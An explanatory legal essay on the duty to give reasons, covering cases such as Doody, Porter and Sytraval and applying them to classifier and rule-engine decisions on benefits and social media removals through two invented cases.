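# The duty to give reasons and AI decisions on online content and public benefits

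## What the duty to give reasons is and how AI systems make these decisions

The duty to give reasons is a legal obligation on a decision-maker to tell the affected person why it made its decision. It belongs mainly to administrative law, which governs how ministers, agencies, councils and other public bodies use their powers. For example, a benefits office that rejects a claim may have to tell the claimant why, and a court may set the rejection aside if the office gave no reasons or inadequate ones.

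The duty to give reasons developed around human officials. Software now makes or prepares many of the same decisions. Benefit agencies calculate entitlement by computer, and online platforms remove posts because a statistical model gave them a high score. A computer system can produce a score, a log of its calculations or a paragraph of generated text, but it is an open question when any of these counts as reasons in the legal sense. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, a study of EU bodies that rely on AI, concluded that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear. It found that neither the data protection rules nor the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps.

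### Where the duty comes from

English common law, which judges develop case by case, has no general duty to give reasons, but the exceptions have grown wide. The leading case is the House of Lords' *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993). Four men were serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for prisons, had fixed the minimum term each would serve for punishment and deterrence. The men could work out roughly how long their terms were (15 years for one, 11 for another) from the dates of their first parole reviews, but the minister declined to say how he had chosen the terms.

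The minister's lawyers argued that a prisoner already knows the facts of his own crime and can deduce the reasoning from those. Lord Mustill, who gave the only full speech, disagreed. The prisoner knew what material had been before the trial court, but not what the judge and the minister had made of it, or whether the minister had relied on anything else. Mustill gave two grounds for a duty to give reasons. The first was fairness. The length of the term was the most important thing in the prisoner's life, yet it came to him with no explanation. As Mustill put it, "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." The second was judicial review, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawfully made, not whether it would have decided the same way. The prisoners had a right to seek such review, but without reasons they had almost no means of finding out whether anything had gone wrong.

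Mustill kept the ruling narrow. He accepted that the law recognised no general duty to give reasons, and he warned prisoners that a difference between the minister's figure and the judges' recommendation would not by itself be enough to bring a court challenge.

Five weeks later, in the High Court case *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, Sedley J sorted the exceptions into two groups. Fairness requires reasons where a decision looks aberrant, or where it affects an interest that the law regards especially highly, such as personal liberty. He also saw a difficulty with group decisions, since any single set of reasons may be artificial.

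Later courts have made both exceptions easier to satisfy. Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) comments on a Court of Appeal case about a football stadium on Green Belt land, the protected countryside around English towns. The council's planning committee approved the stadium against a planning officer's recommendation and gave no reasons. The decision was not aberrant, because councils sometimes allow building on such land, yet all three judges held that the committee owed reasons. One of them, Sales LJ, said that a decision which departs from established policy carries an "onus of justification". Another, Elias LJ, thought the common law was moving towards a rule that reasons "should be given unless there is a proper justification for not doing so", but he did not adopt that rule.

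In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), another planning dispute, the UK Supreme Court also declined to adopt a general common law duty for public authorities to give reasons. Lord Carnwath approved the stadium ruling and said judges should fill gaps in the statutory rules only where the policy grounds for doing so are particularly strong. Sales LJ had worried that a duty to give reasons might deter volunteers from serving on councils and slow down the planning system. Lord Carnwath answered that a committee must have rational grounds in any event, so the only question is when it must disclose them, and that requiring its reasons to be "capable of articulation" is not unduly burdensome. This is persuasive for a committee that has just debated a proposal, but less obviously true for an organisation whose decision came from a statistical model, because there may be no grounds that anyone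 could put into words.

In American law, the duty to give reasons has two sources. The first is the Constitution, which forbids government to take away a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court applied that guarantee to welfare payments. Before an agency stops a recipient's benefit, it must send a timely notice detailing its reasons and give the recipient a chance to answer them in person. The official who then decides need not write a full opinion, but "should state the reasons for his determination" and indicate the evidence behind it. The second source is the federal Administrative Procedure Act. Section 555(e) requires an agency that denies a written application or request to give prompt notice with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory.

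The European Union's founding texts include the duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2016) sets out a right to good administration, which under paragraph 2(c) includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". Paragraph 1 applies this right to the Union's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, which do not include a town hall in Spain or a benefits office in Ireland. Inga Kawka, writing on fines that national authorities impose, explains that the duty can still apply to such offices through an unwritten general principle of good administration in EU law, which applies to national proceedings and covers the right to a reasoned decision. National offices are also subject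 to their own countries' administrative law.

A person refused a benefit usually has some right to reasons, but the source and strength of that right vary from place to place. Reasons are *adequate* when they meet the legal standard for how much they must contain, even if the decision is wrong.

### What reasons are for

In the stadium case, Elias LJ listed the benefits of giving reasons. His list, which Public Law for Everyone quotes at length, is a good guide to what courts expect the duty to achieve.

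Reasons let the affected person understand the decision and contest it. Elias LJ thought that people who understand a decision may also accept it more readily. Reasons are more useful in practice when the person does not accept the decision. For example, a claimant who learns that an office counted the wrong income can send in the right payslip.

Reasons also allow a court to review a decision. This was Mustill's second route to the duty in *Doody*, and in the Dover case Carnwath treated it as a main justification for the duty. He added the principle of openness, because justice should be seen to be done. This widened the audience for reasons, since planning decisions concern many people besides the applicant, and a decision that departs from policy affects how officials will treat later applications.

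The remaining purpose is to discipline the decision-maker. Someone who must explain a decision in writing is more likely to notice when there is no good reason for it. Sedley J said that giving reasons may "concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions".

When a conscientious official writes down the reasons for a decision, one document serves all of these purposes. When software decides, a notice written afterwards may help the recipient, and perhaps a court, but it cannot have made anyone think carefully about the case, because nobody considered it. The duty can then discipline only the people who wrote the rules into code, chose the training examples or set the cut-off. They did that work months earlier, with thousands of cases in mind rather than any particular person's. A duty to explain each refusal might still influence them, provided they expect to have to defend individual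 decisions.

### Public bodies and private platforms

All the law described so far binds public authorities, but Facebook, YouTube and TikTok belong to private companies. When such a company makes a *moderation decision*, meaning that it restricts a post, its visibility, its earnings or an account, the user cannot ordinarily seek judicial review, and neither *Doody* nor the due process clause applies. A platform owes reasons only if it has promised them in its terms of service or if legislation requires them. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires companies that host users' content to send a statement of reasons to users they restrict.

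The tests that courts have built for public bodies therefore apply to platforms by analogy, or because a legislature has written something similar into a statute. The analogy is closest for the first purpose, because a person whose post has been removed needs to know why for much the same reasons as a person whose benefits claim has failed. It is weaker elsewhere because a benefits office applies rules that a legislature made and that courts interpret with authority, whereas a platform writes its own rules, can change them when it chooses, and has a commercial interest in how strictly it enforces them. A large platform also restricts far more items in a day than any committee could discuss in a year.

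### Three kinds of system

"AI decision" covers systems that work in very different ways, and the difference decides what kind of reasons anyone can get out of them.

The oldest kind of system is the *rule engine*. Programmers write out a legal rule, such as an income limit, as instructions. The program collects the facts the rule requires, often from another agency's records, performs the calculation, compares the result with the limit and issues a decision. Many people would not call this AI, but it is included here because it decides large numbers of benefit cases and raises the same legal questions. Every step is traceable, so an engineer can explain exactly how the program reached a given figure. Mistakes tend to come from the data or from the translation of law into code. For example, a statute may refer to a person's monthly income, which could have several meanings, and the programmer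 must choose one by specifying which payments to add up and between which dates.

To build a *classifier*, developers gather thousands of posts that people have labelled as hate speech or as acceptable. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as they can. The finished model converts a new post into numbers and returns a score, here between 0 and 1, for how likely the post is to be hate speech. The platform sets a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. The model holds statistical associations between features of posts and the labels people gave them, rather than the platform's written rule on hate speech. If the labellers saw few examples of some exception to that rule, the model will probably handle the exception badly.

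The threshold is a policy choice, and a little arithmetic shows what kind. Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that among posts scoring *p* a share *p* really do break the rule. (Many classifiers' scores are not calibrated, and then 0.83 does not mean 83 per cent.) Write *W* for the harm of removing an innocent post and *M* for the harm of leaving up a bad one. Removal does less expected harm than inaction when

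*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, that is, when *p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *M*.

At a threshold of 0.80, the left-hand side is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. A platform that picks 0.80 on this basis treats one wrongful removal as four times as bad as one missed violation, and accepts that it will wrongly remove about twenty of every hundred posts that score exactly 0.80. Someone should be able to defend that ratio, but the defence would be about posts in general, not the post a particular user wrote.

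The newest kind is the *large language model*, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. An organisation can use one as a judge by giving it the rules and the post and asking for a verdict with a rationale. Since the written rules are part of the input, the model can in principle take account of an exception that a classifier never learned. An organisation can also use one as a drafter, which only writes the letter after an official or another program has decided. Both uses produce fluent prose that resembles an official's reasons. However, a drafter's letter cannot be a record of how the decision was made unless someone gives the model that record, and a judge's rationale may not match whatever produced the verdict.

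Real systems often combine these. A classifier might flag a post, a language model might check it against the rules, and a human moderator might see only the cases where the two results differ.

### Two invented cases

Two cases, both invented, make the legal tests easier to compare.

In **Case A**, a social media user quotes a slur to condemn it, which the platform's rules allow. The platform's classifier gives the post a score of 0.83 for hate speech. The removal threshold is 0.80, so the system takes the post down.

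**Case B, the refused benefit.** A benefit has an income limit of €1,400 a month. The applicant earns €900 a month. Her employer pays her on 1 March and again on 29 March, and the system counts both payments in the same assessment period. This brings her counted income to €1,800, which is €400 over the limit, so the system refuses the claim.

Neither system malfunctioned. In Case A, the classifier produced a score and the platform applied its threshold correctly, but the removal is wrong under the platform's rules. In Case B, the rule engine correctly added two genuine payments, but the system refused a woman whose wage is €500 below the limit. Whether that refusal is lawful depends on what the benefit rules mean by a month's income.

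### Explanation and justification

The two cases show the difference between an *explanation* of how an output came about and a *justification* of the decision under the governing rule, which much discussion of "explainable AI" blurs. People use "reasons" for both. Administrative law requires justification, although this usually depends on some explanation. The prisoners in *Doody* wanted to know how the minister had arrived at their terms so that they could test whether he had been entitled to set them. In the stadium case, Sales LJ referred to an onus of *justification*, which a bare chronology of the committee's meeting would not have discharged.

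In Case A, the platform can easily give a complete and truthful explanation by saying that the post scored 0.83 and that it removes anything above 0.80. An engineer could add that the slur contributed most to the score. None of this justifies the removal. To justify it, the platform would have to say that the post broke the hate speech rule and why the allowance for quoting to condemn did not protect it. The platform cannot truthfully say this, because the allowance covers the post. The user could read the full technical account without learning whether the platform had considered that she was condemning the word.

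The problem in Case B is harder to see because the explanation looks so much like a justification. "Your income in the period was €1,800 and the limit is €1,400" gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion that follows from them. An official working under the American statute might even think such a refusal self-explanatory. But it assumes that adding up the wages received in the window is the right way to measure monthly income, which is the point the applicant would want to dispute. Her position is much like the prisoners', because she knows her own wages but not what the system made of them. A notice with the two payment dates and the limits of the window would let her see the problem quickly, while one with only the total might send her looking for a mistake in her employer's payroll.

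## How clear and specific reasons must be

Courts have often had to decide how much a decision-maker must tell someone in the position of the applicant in Case B. English courts have answered this mostly in planning disputes, and the standard starting point is the House of Lords' decision in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004).

### The English test

Mrs Porter was a 62-year-old Romany Gypsy who had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on land she owned in the Green Belt. She had no planning permission, and national policy allowed a home there only in "very special circumstances". A planning inspector found that her Gypsy status, her chronic ill health and the lack of any other site together amounted to such circumstances, and gave her permission for only as long as she needed the home. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission because it wanted "a much fuller analysis",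 but the House of Lords restored it. Lord Brown, writing for a unanimous panel, summarised the law on adequate reasons and said it would be a benefit if his summary discouraged such challenges.

Under that summary, reasons must be intelligible, so that a reader can understand why the decision was made. They must also state the decision-maker's conclusions on the "principal important controversial issues" and show how it resolved any question of law or fact. A readable letter can therefore still fail if it doesn't address the point in dispute. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* gives an example from 2000. Landowners complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman that a government department should have pressed a county council to compensate them for blight from a road scheme. The Ombudsman found no maladministration. Dyson J quashed the report, holding that a challenge succeeds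 whenever the decision-maker gives no reasons for its finding on a principal controversial issue.

Reasons need not cover lesser points. The inspector did not discuss Mrs Porter's years of living on the site unlawfully, in defiance of enforcement action, and the Court of Appeal thought this omission invalidated his decision. Lord Brown disagreed, because her unlawful occupation was not a main issue between the parties and the inspector plainly knew about it, having summarised the site's history.

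Reasons must also leave no substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error, for example by misunderstanding a policy. Judges do not find such doubt easily, and a doubt that only a lawyer could construct, by setting one paragraph against another, is not enough. Lord Brown quoted Sir Thomas Bingham, who had asked in an earlier case whether a minister's letter left "genuine as opposed to forensic doubt" about what the minister had decided and why.

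How much detail reasons need depends on the issues, not on how important the decision is. Lord Brown suspected that the Court of Appeal had asked for more detail because it cared about the Green Belt. The dispute over Mrs Porter's home depended on one value judgment, which the inspector could explain in a few paragraphs. Lord Brown said that others might have decided differently, but that "there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector".

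Courts are stricter about reasons on questions of law. In an earlier planning case that Lord Brown relied on, Lord Bridge said that if a decision depended on a legal question and the reasons do not show how the decision-maker answered it, the challenger need show nothing more. An unexplained finding on a disputed fact may also be enough. If the decision was essentially discretionary, the challenger must show that the gap in the reasons raises a substantial doubt about whether the decision was lawful. In Case B, what counts as a month's income is a legal question, and a notice that gives only the total and the limit does not show how that question was answered.

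### The EU and Australian versions

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, restated the EU formula in *Commission v Sytraval* (1998). A statement of reasons must disclose the institution's reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion", so that the people concerned can learn the reasons and a court can review them. As in England, the institution need not go into every fact and point of law, and judges read its words in context. The amount of detail required also depends on the interest affected people may have in an explanation. EU law therefore seems to leave more room than English law to require fuller reasons when more is at stake for the reader.

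The case concerned a complaint that France was giving state aid, in effect a subsidy, to Sécuripost, a security company that used staff and premises from the post office. The European Commission found no aid. The complainants had pointed out that the post office would take its officials back if Sécuripost cut jobs, which spared the company redundancy pay, but the Commission did not respond. The complainants had also objected that Sécuripost paid no unemployment insurance contributions for these officials. The Commission replied that none were due because officials have guaranteed jobs. The court held the reasons inadequate on both points.

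The second failure is more instructive because the Commission did give a reason. It explained why the company did not pay the contributions, but the complainants wanted a justification, in the sense used in the first section, for its view that avoiding this cost was not a subsidy.

The Court of Justice also thought that the lower court had pushed the duty too far. The lower court had criticised the Commission for failing to compare Sécuripost's rent with what its competitors paid. That criticism was about a poor investigation, which is a separate ground of challenge. Reasons can be adequate even when they clearly show that the decision-maker did a bad job.

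Under section 25D of Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901, a decision-maker who must give written reasons under any other federal Act must also state what it found on the important factual questions and refer to the evidence for each finding. The reference to evidence is valuable where software has made the decision. In Case B, an official would have to identify the wage records as well as the total, and this would probably reveal the two payment dates.

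### Standard wording

None of these tests prohibits templates. A housing office can write "your form reached us on 4 April and the deadline was 31 March" to everyone who applies late, changing only the dates. Danish law accepts such standard wording as long as the authority connects it to the circumstances of the case. In *Westminster City Council v Great Portland Estates* (1985), Lord Scarman allowed an English authority to repeat its earlier reasons where nobody had raised a new point.

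A template is inadequate if it does not answer a specific point the person raised, as happened in *Sytraval*, or if it is so general that it would fit any refusal. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and scholars of nine other legal systems examine a hypothetical example. A Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the local authority refuses the licence because granting it "would be contrary to the public interest". Zußner considers the refusal unlawful in Austria. Ms Tramp need not see the program's source code, but she must be able to understand the factors that counted against her. Parona, writing on EU law, concludes that merely referring to an unintelligible AI opinion does not meet even the relaxed standard that applies when context supplies what the stated reasons omit.

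Human officials also give generic reasons. Wang describes a 2021 ruling by the high court of Zhejiang province, in eastern China, about an application for a licence to sell bottled gas. The housing bureau had repeated that gas is flammable, explosive and toxic. This was true, but it applied to every gas seller in the province, and the bureau had produced no evidence that this applicant failed any of the legal conditions.

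"The model scored it as high risk" has the same weakness, although a number makes it look more specific. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, who wrote the American answer on Ms Tramp's licence, point to a similar rule in American credit law: a lender must give a rejected applicant specific reasons, and citing a low credit score is not enough. The U.S. Supreme Court made a related point in 1968, when a transport commission had assumed that average costs across a territory matched the costs of particular North–South freight traffic. The record did not even show what that traffic was. The court said that if judges accepted the assumption because of the commission's expertise, the requirement of reasoned findings "would become lost in the haze of so-called expertise". Much the same objection applies to a classifier's score, which is also an inference about one member of a group from the group as a whole.

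### What follows when reasons are inadequate

Under the English planning statute, anyone who challenges a decision because of its poor reasons must show that those reasons caused substantial prejudice. Lord Bridge treated prejudice and the adequacy of the reasons as a single question. He expected prejudice to arise in three main ways: a reader may be unable to tell whether the decision was lawful, a developer who is refused permission may be unable to judge whether a different scheme would succeed, and an opponent may be unable to tell how the decision will affect later applications. If the challenge succeeds, the court quashes the decision and the authority normally decides again.

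EU courts are stricter. The Court of Justice treats the duty to give reasons as an essential procedural requirement, so judges must raise a breach even if nobody has complained of one. In *Sytraval*, two objections that were unanswered or badly answered were enough for the whole decision to be annulled.

An American court is more likely to ask the agency what it meant. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a group wanted to open a bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who licenses national banks, refused in a brief letter, writing that the factors in support "are not favorable". He reconsidered and refused again because he could not reach "a favorable conclusion as to the need factor", and he listed the deposits of five local institutions. The appeal court, in *Pitts v. Camp*, thought even a cursory reading showed that he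 had not stated his ground, and it ordered a trial at which both sides would present their evidence from the beginning.

The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong remedy. A judge who cannot follow an agency's reasons should obtain further explanation from the agency, through sworn statements or testimony, and should not retry the matter. But the Comptroller's letters, though curt, did give his decisive reason, that the town did not need another bank, so his refusal had to be judged on that finding alone. If the existing record could not support the finding, the reviewing court had to set the refusal aside and send the application back to him.

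This remedy assumes that somebody knows the missing reasons. The Comptroller could give a sworn statement about what he had thought of the banking market in Hartsville. If a court asked for an explanation of the classifier's result in Case A, an engineer could run the post through the classifier again and get the same 0.83. Sending such a case back is useful only if a person then considers it, or if the organisation kept records that let someone work out what happened.

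German law does not currently allow full automation of discretionary decisions, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider what would happen if it did. If an authority could not give reasons because it had set up an opaque algorithm, they expect that a court would order a new decision and forbid the authority to use the algorithm for it. Dutch courts, according to Verboeket and van den Brink, can annul a badly reasoned decision but leave its effects in place once the authority has supplied proper reasons, so Ms Tramp could win her case and still have no licence.

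### One standard for people and machines?

Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, defends the position, developed with colleagues, that software should meet the human standard of reason-giving, "no more, no less". The law requires a benefits officer to connect the facts to the rule in a way that lets the claimant appeal, not to describe what happened in her brain. A list of a model's internal weights would help the claimant no more than a scan of the officer's brain. Keeping one standard also leaves the agency fully responsible, because people can still question it in ordinary language. Slosser suggests a blind test in which a person and a system each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official finalises the more convincing draft without knowing which is which. He limits the proposal to routine cases that officials decide on paper with many earlier decisions to guide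 them.

Slosser is surely right about source code, but his account of the human standard is a problem. He says a refused applicant usually receives boilerplate stating the rules, a vague line saying that her information did not fit the criteria, and instructions for appealing. That may well describe what offices send out, but courts require more once there is a real dispute, and a letter like that would have failed in *Sytraval*. Slosser concedes that using current practice as the standard may entrench institutions' reluctance to go into detail. His proposal would be much stronger if it used the standard that judges apply.

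Lord Brown's test needs some adjustment when it is applied to software. He could accept short decision letters because their readers had been through a public inquiry and knew all the arguments. He also pointed out that Mrs Porter's inspector was "highly experienced and qualified". An automated refusal often arrives before the applicant has argued anything, so she lacks the background to make sense of a short notice. It is also hard to see why a court should give a classifier the benefit of the doubt on a type of post that it is known to handle badly. The same legal test would therefore require a fuller notice for an automated decision than for an inspector's. This is compatible with Lord Carnwath's view in the Dover case that the content of the duty should not in principle vary with the procedure behind a decision, because the test has always taken account of what the reader already knows.

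*Reasoned A(I)dministration* asks whether the duty can still work when an EU body uses AI only to inform its decisions. Ms Tramp's case shows the difficulty. A human official signed the refusal of her licence, and "the program advised against it" may be a clear and truthful account of everything that official thought. But all the substance is in the program's recommendation, which nobody has explained.

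In *Evolving AI-based Automation*, Galetta and Hofmann go beyond the ordinary standard. They want the authority to disclose the factors behind the individual decision, and also that it used an automated tool, which databases the tool drew on and how the system works. Yet they are unimpressed by early experience with the French law of 2016, which gives people a right to learn an algorithm's criteria and weightings, because understanding a system in detail may do little to help people understand their own case. The same doubt applies to the system-level disclosures they propose. They make a better point when they argue that information about the system cannot replace an account of how the authority used a particular person's data.

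Dutch courts have a way to put this into practice. Verboeket and van den Brink describe a 2018 judgment that separates the data an authority enters for a particular decision from the standard data in the system. The authority must disclose the first kind on its own initiative, and the second if the person explains that she needs it for her appeal. Under this approach, the applicant in Case B would get her payment dates without having to ask for them or read any code.

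Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026) compares many of the same legal systems. Under nearly all of them, a refusal is unlawful if the only reason given is the machine's answer. She argues that a larger change is also under way, as the duty moves from producing a formally reasoned document towards making the choice comprehensible. The reasoning no longer has to be a written paragraph, as long as the individual and the court can understand the process that led to the decision. With systems that learn from data, an authority cannot list the premises in advance, so it must work backwards from outputs and check whether the overall pattern is lawful. Ferrari Zumbini describes this as a move from justifying the individual decision to justifying the automated process as a whole.

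Checks on the whole decision process seem useful alongside individual reasons, but they should not replace them. In the Dutch child benefits scandal, an algorithm wrongly flagged thousands of families for fraud. The disproportionate effect on foreigners emerged only from an overview of many decisions, and even a detailed letter to one family would not have shown it. But a process can be defensible overall and still leave individuals without an answer about their own case. In Case A, a good argument for the threshold would not justify removing that particular post.

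The most direct judicial warning about opacity came in June 2022, when the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) decided *Ligue des droits humains*. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) concerned a directive under which EU states systematically process airline passengers' data to look for terrorists and serious criminals. The directive required authorities to use "pre-determined" criteria. The court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight they give them, "without human intervention or review". It also warned that, given the opacity of AI, "it might be impossible to understand the reason why" a program had flagged someone (quoted in Rotenberg, 2022). According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court thought this could deprive people of their right to effective judicial protection under Article 47 of the EU Charter.

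Readers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Rotenberg sees a red line for machine learning. Galetta and Hofmann regard the passage on self-learning systems as an aside that did not decide the case, and think it excludes only technology whose actions humans cannot review. The narrower reading fits the court's words better. Developers commonly fix a classifier's internal numbers after training, so it does not rewrite its own criteria in use. The concern about opacity can still apply to such a model, because it can be just as difficult to understand as one that keeps learning. The judgment interprets a single directive on security screening and does not directly govern benefits or social media posts, but its point about effective review would apply to any public decision that a person has a right to challenge in court.

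### Grading a removal notice

*Porter* does not bind a private platform, but Lord Brown's summary is a convenient way to grade a notice in Case A. Suppose that the user receives this:

> We removed your post for hate speech.

The notice does not address the obvious issue, which is whether the allowance for quoting a slur to condemn it protects the post. The same notice might be nearly enough for a post that hurled the slur at someone, since there would be little to dispute. Here, the user cannot tell whether the platform missed her condemnation, noticed it and thought it insincere, or bans the word in all circumstances, and each possibility would call for a different appeal. She is also in the position of Lord Bridge's refused developer, because she does not know whether she could post the same thing with the word masked. She would still not know these things if the notice included the score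 and the threshold.

A better notice might read:

> We removed your post under our hate speech rule because of the word in quotation marks in your second sentence. The rule allows people to quote a slur to condemn it. We did not apply that exception because we found nothing in the post that rejects the word.

This notice is under sixty words long and would meet Lord Brown's standard, because it names the rule, identifies the offending word and resolves the main issue. It is wrong, because the post does condemn the slur, but the user can see the mistake and point to the sentence that the platform overlooked. A moderator who had read the post too quickly could honestly have written this notice. The classifier in Case A gives the platform no basis for it, because a score of 0.83 contains no finding about the exception.

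Suppose the user appeals the first notice and writes that she quoted the word to condemn it. The platform replies with another standard text: "We have reviewed your post and confirmed that it breaks our rules." The large number of posts might have excused a short first notice, but it is a much weaker excuse for this reply, because the user raised one specific objection and the platform ignored it, as the Commission did with the complaint about redundancy pay.

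## Whether the reasons rest on relevant considerations

A notice can be clear and still show that the decision was unlawful. If a housing officer writes "I refused you because your brother insulted me", the applicant knows why she was refused, but a court will quash the refusal because the insult has nothing to do with housing. A *relevant consideration* is a matter that the law requires or allows the decision-maker to weigh. Reasons are often the only evidence of what the decision-maker weighed, so courts usually start with them when checking relevance.

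### Required, permitted and forbidden matters

The English rule comes from *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). A 1932 Act let councils license cinemas to open on Sundays, on whatever conditions they thought fit. The council in Wednesbury barred children under fifteen, even with a parent, and a cinema's owners challenged the condition as unreasonable. The Court of Appeal ruled against them. Lord Greene held that an authority must consider every matter that its statute requires it to consider, expressly or by implication, and must disregard irrelevant ones. His example of an irrelevant matter was the red hair of a teacher dismissed because of it.

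Decision-makers are neither required nor forbidden to consider many matters. The leading modern case on such matters is the UK Supreme Court's *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Heathrow Airport Ltd* (2020), about plans for a third runway. As Estates Gazette summarises the law, a decision-maker may choose whether to consider a matter the statute does not mention, unless it is "so obviously material" that ignoring it would be irrational.

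The decision-maker normally decides how much weight to give a relevant matter. The cinema's owners could not deny that children's health and morals were a proper concern for a council, and Lord Greene thought this nearly decided the case. People disagreed honestly about children at Sunday films, and Parliament had left the choice to the council. A judge can therefore ask whether an official considered a claimant's illness, but not ordinarily whether the official gave it enough weight. The exception is a decision that no reasonable authority could have reached, which the next section covers under the rationality test.

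When a statute grants a power and lists no criteria, judges work out what is relevant from the statute's purpose. The House of Lords did this in *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England received the highest milk price of any region. For about ten years they had urged the Milk Marketing Board to widen the gap, which it had fixed when transporting milk from remoter regions cost much less. Most of the Board's members represented regions that would lose money from the change. An Act of 1958 let the Minister of Agriculture refer complaints to an investigating committee, but he refused to refer the farmers' complaint and claimed an "unfettered discretion". Lord Reid said Parliament must have meant the minister to use his discretion "to promote the policy and objects of the Act".

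Lord Reid then examined each of the minister's reasons. The minister thought the complaint raised issues that were too wide, but wide issues were to be expected under the Act, since a committee's report could lead him to revoke the whole marketing scheme. He also thought he owed no duty to the producers of any particular region, and Lord Reid found nothing in the Act to support that. The farmers won, and eight days after the judgment, according to Hansard (1968), the minister told Parliament that he was sending their complaint to the committee. Lord Reid could examine the minister's reasons only because the ministry's letters had set out what the minister took into account.

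### Policies without exceptions

An authority that considers the right matters can still act unlawfully if it applies a policy so rigidly that it never considers exceptions. Lawyers call this *fettering* a discretion. The main case is *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), decided by the House of Lords. British Oxygen delivered gas in returnable metal cylinders that cost about £20 each, and had spent more than £4 million on them in three years. It wanted government investment grants, but officials had a rule against paying grants on items that cost less than £25. The statute contained no such limit.

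The House of Lords let the rule stand. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry dealing with many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule". He saw no objection to this as long as the ministry did not "shut [its] ears" and was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say", although it did not have to hold an oral hearing. The officials had carefully considered British Oxygen's arguments, and he had no doubt they would continue to do so.

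### What a model takes into account

These cases concern what an official had in mind. A model has nothing comparable for a judge to examine, so a reviewer needs another way to establish which considerations affected its output. In two lectures, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) and *AI and Public Law* (2025), Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court justice who earlier sat on the stadium case, described two ways an official who relies on a model could break the relevance rules. The official might let the model's output crowd out other relevant matters, or might use the output for a decision it was never meant to support, and so rely on something irrelevant.

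That analysis assumes there is an official, but there was none in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a January 2021 decision of the Oversight Board. Facebook, now Meta, set up the Board to review its moderation decisions. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for a breast cancer campaign, with eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity in photographs removed the post, although the company's nudity rule expressly allowed uncovered nipples for "breast cancer awareness". The user appealed to the company and then to the Board. Facebook discovered its mistake only when the Board took up the case, and it restored the post in December, after the campaign month had ended.

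The Board found that the system had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* denied this, saying that the model's predictions took account of text on images. Meta said it could not train the model to allow everything containing the words "breast cancer", because people also added them to forbidden nude images to evade the system. It added that the model had learned from few breast cancer posts, because they were rare compared with nudity that broke the rules.

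In legal terms, the Board described a failure to consider a required matter, which would be unlawful for a public authority. Meta's account is closer to a complaint about the weight given to that matter, and a court would not normally intervene on that ground. An engineer could check whether the words mattered by running the image through the classifier again without them. A higher score would mean the words had carried some weight, while an unchanged score would mean they had made no difference.

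Even in that second situation, the weight argument should fail, because the nudity rule allowed images of this kind. Once a post qualified, no one had to balance health education against nudity. A model that only slightly lowers its score for health posts has not applied the exception. A reviewer therefore needs evidence that the model received the protected context and that this context can change the outcome.

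Meta also said that it typically launches automated removal only when the system is at least as accurate as human reviewers. That standard is reasonable, but it does not show whether the system takes an exception into account. Suppose that 1,000 posts show nudity and that the exception protects 20 of them. A system that removes all 1,000 is 98 per cent accurate even though it wrongly removes every protected post. A reviewer would need a separate error rate for health posts to detect this.

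### When inputs and legal criteria differ

Many inputs correlate with a legal criterion without being the same thing. Officials often use indirect evidence, such as a payslip to show income, and this is not wrong in itself. It becomes a problem when they decide on the evidence without considering whether the criterion is met. Lord Greene mentioned an earlier case in which a council paid its lowest-grade workers £4 a week, a figure it chose without regard to the factors that normally determine wages. The judges concluded that the council had not really fixed a wage at all.

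In Case B, payments received in the window will usually match the applicant's monthly income, but not when her employer pays her twice within it. A reviewer would need to know what each input is meant to be evidence of, how often the two differ, and whether the applicant can correct the result. Sales, using a list from the legal scholar Marion Oswald, would have courts ask whether each input has an "explainable and ultimately justifiable link" to the purpose of the decision. They would also check how accurate the system is in live use, how important the matters outside the model are, and how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction.

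Inputs can also act as proxies for a factor the law forbids decision-makers to consider. An office that deletes ethnicity from its data but keeps postcodes may still treat ethnic groups differently, because postcode and ethnicity are often correlated. In content moderation, a slur can act as a similar proxy. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta wrongly removed even though its policy allows people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way. In one, a Turkish speaker cheerfully used a reclaimed slur for gay men to describe themselves. The Board does not say whether software removed these posts, but a classifier that relied heavily on the word would tend to silence the people the rule is meant to protect, because they are the ones who reclaim it.

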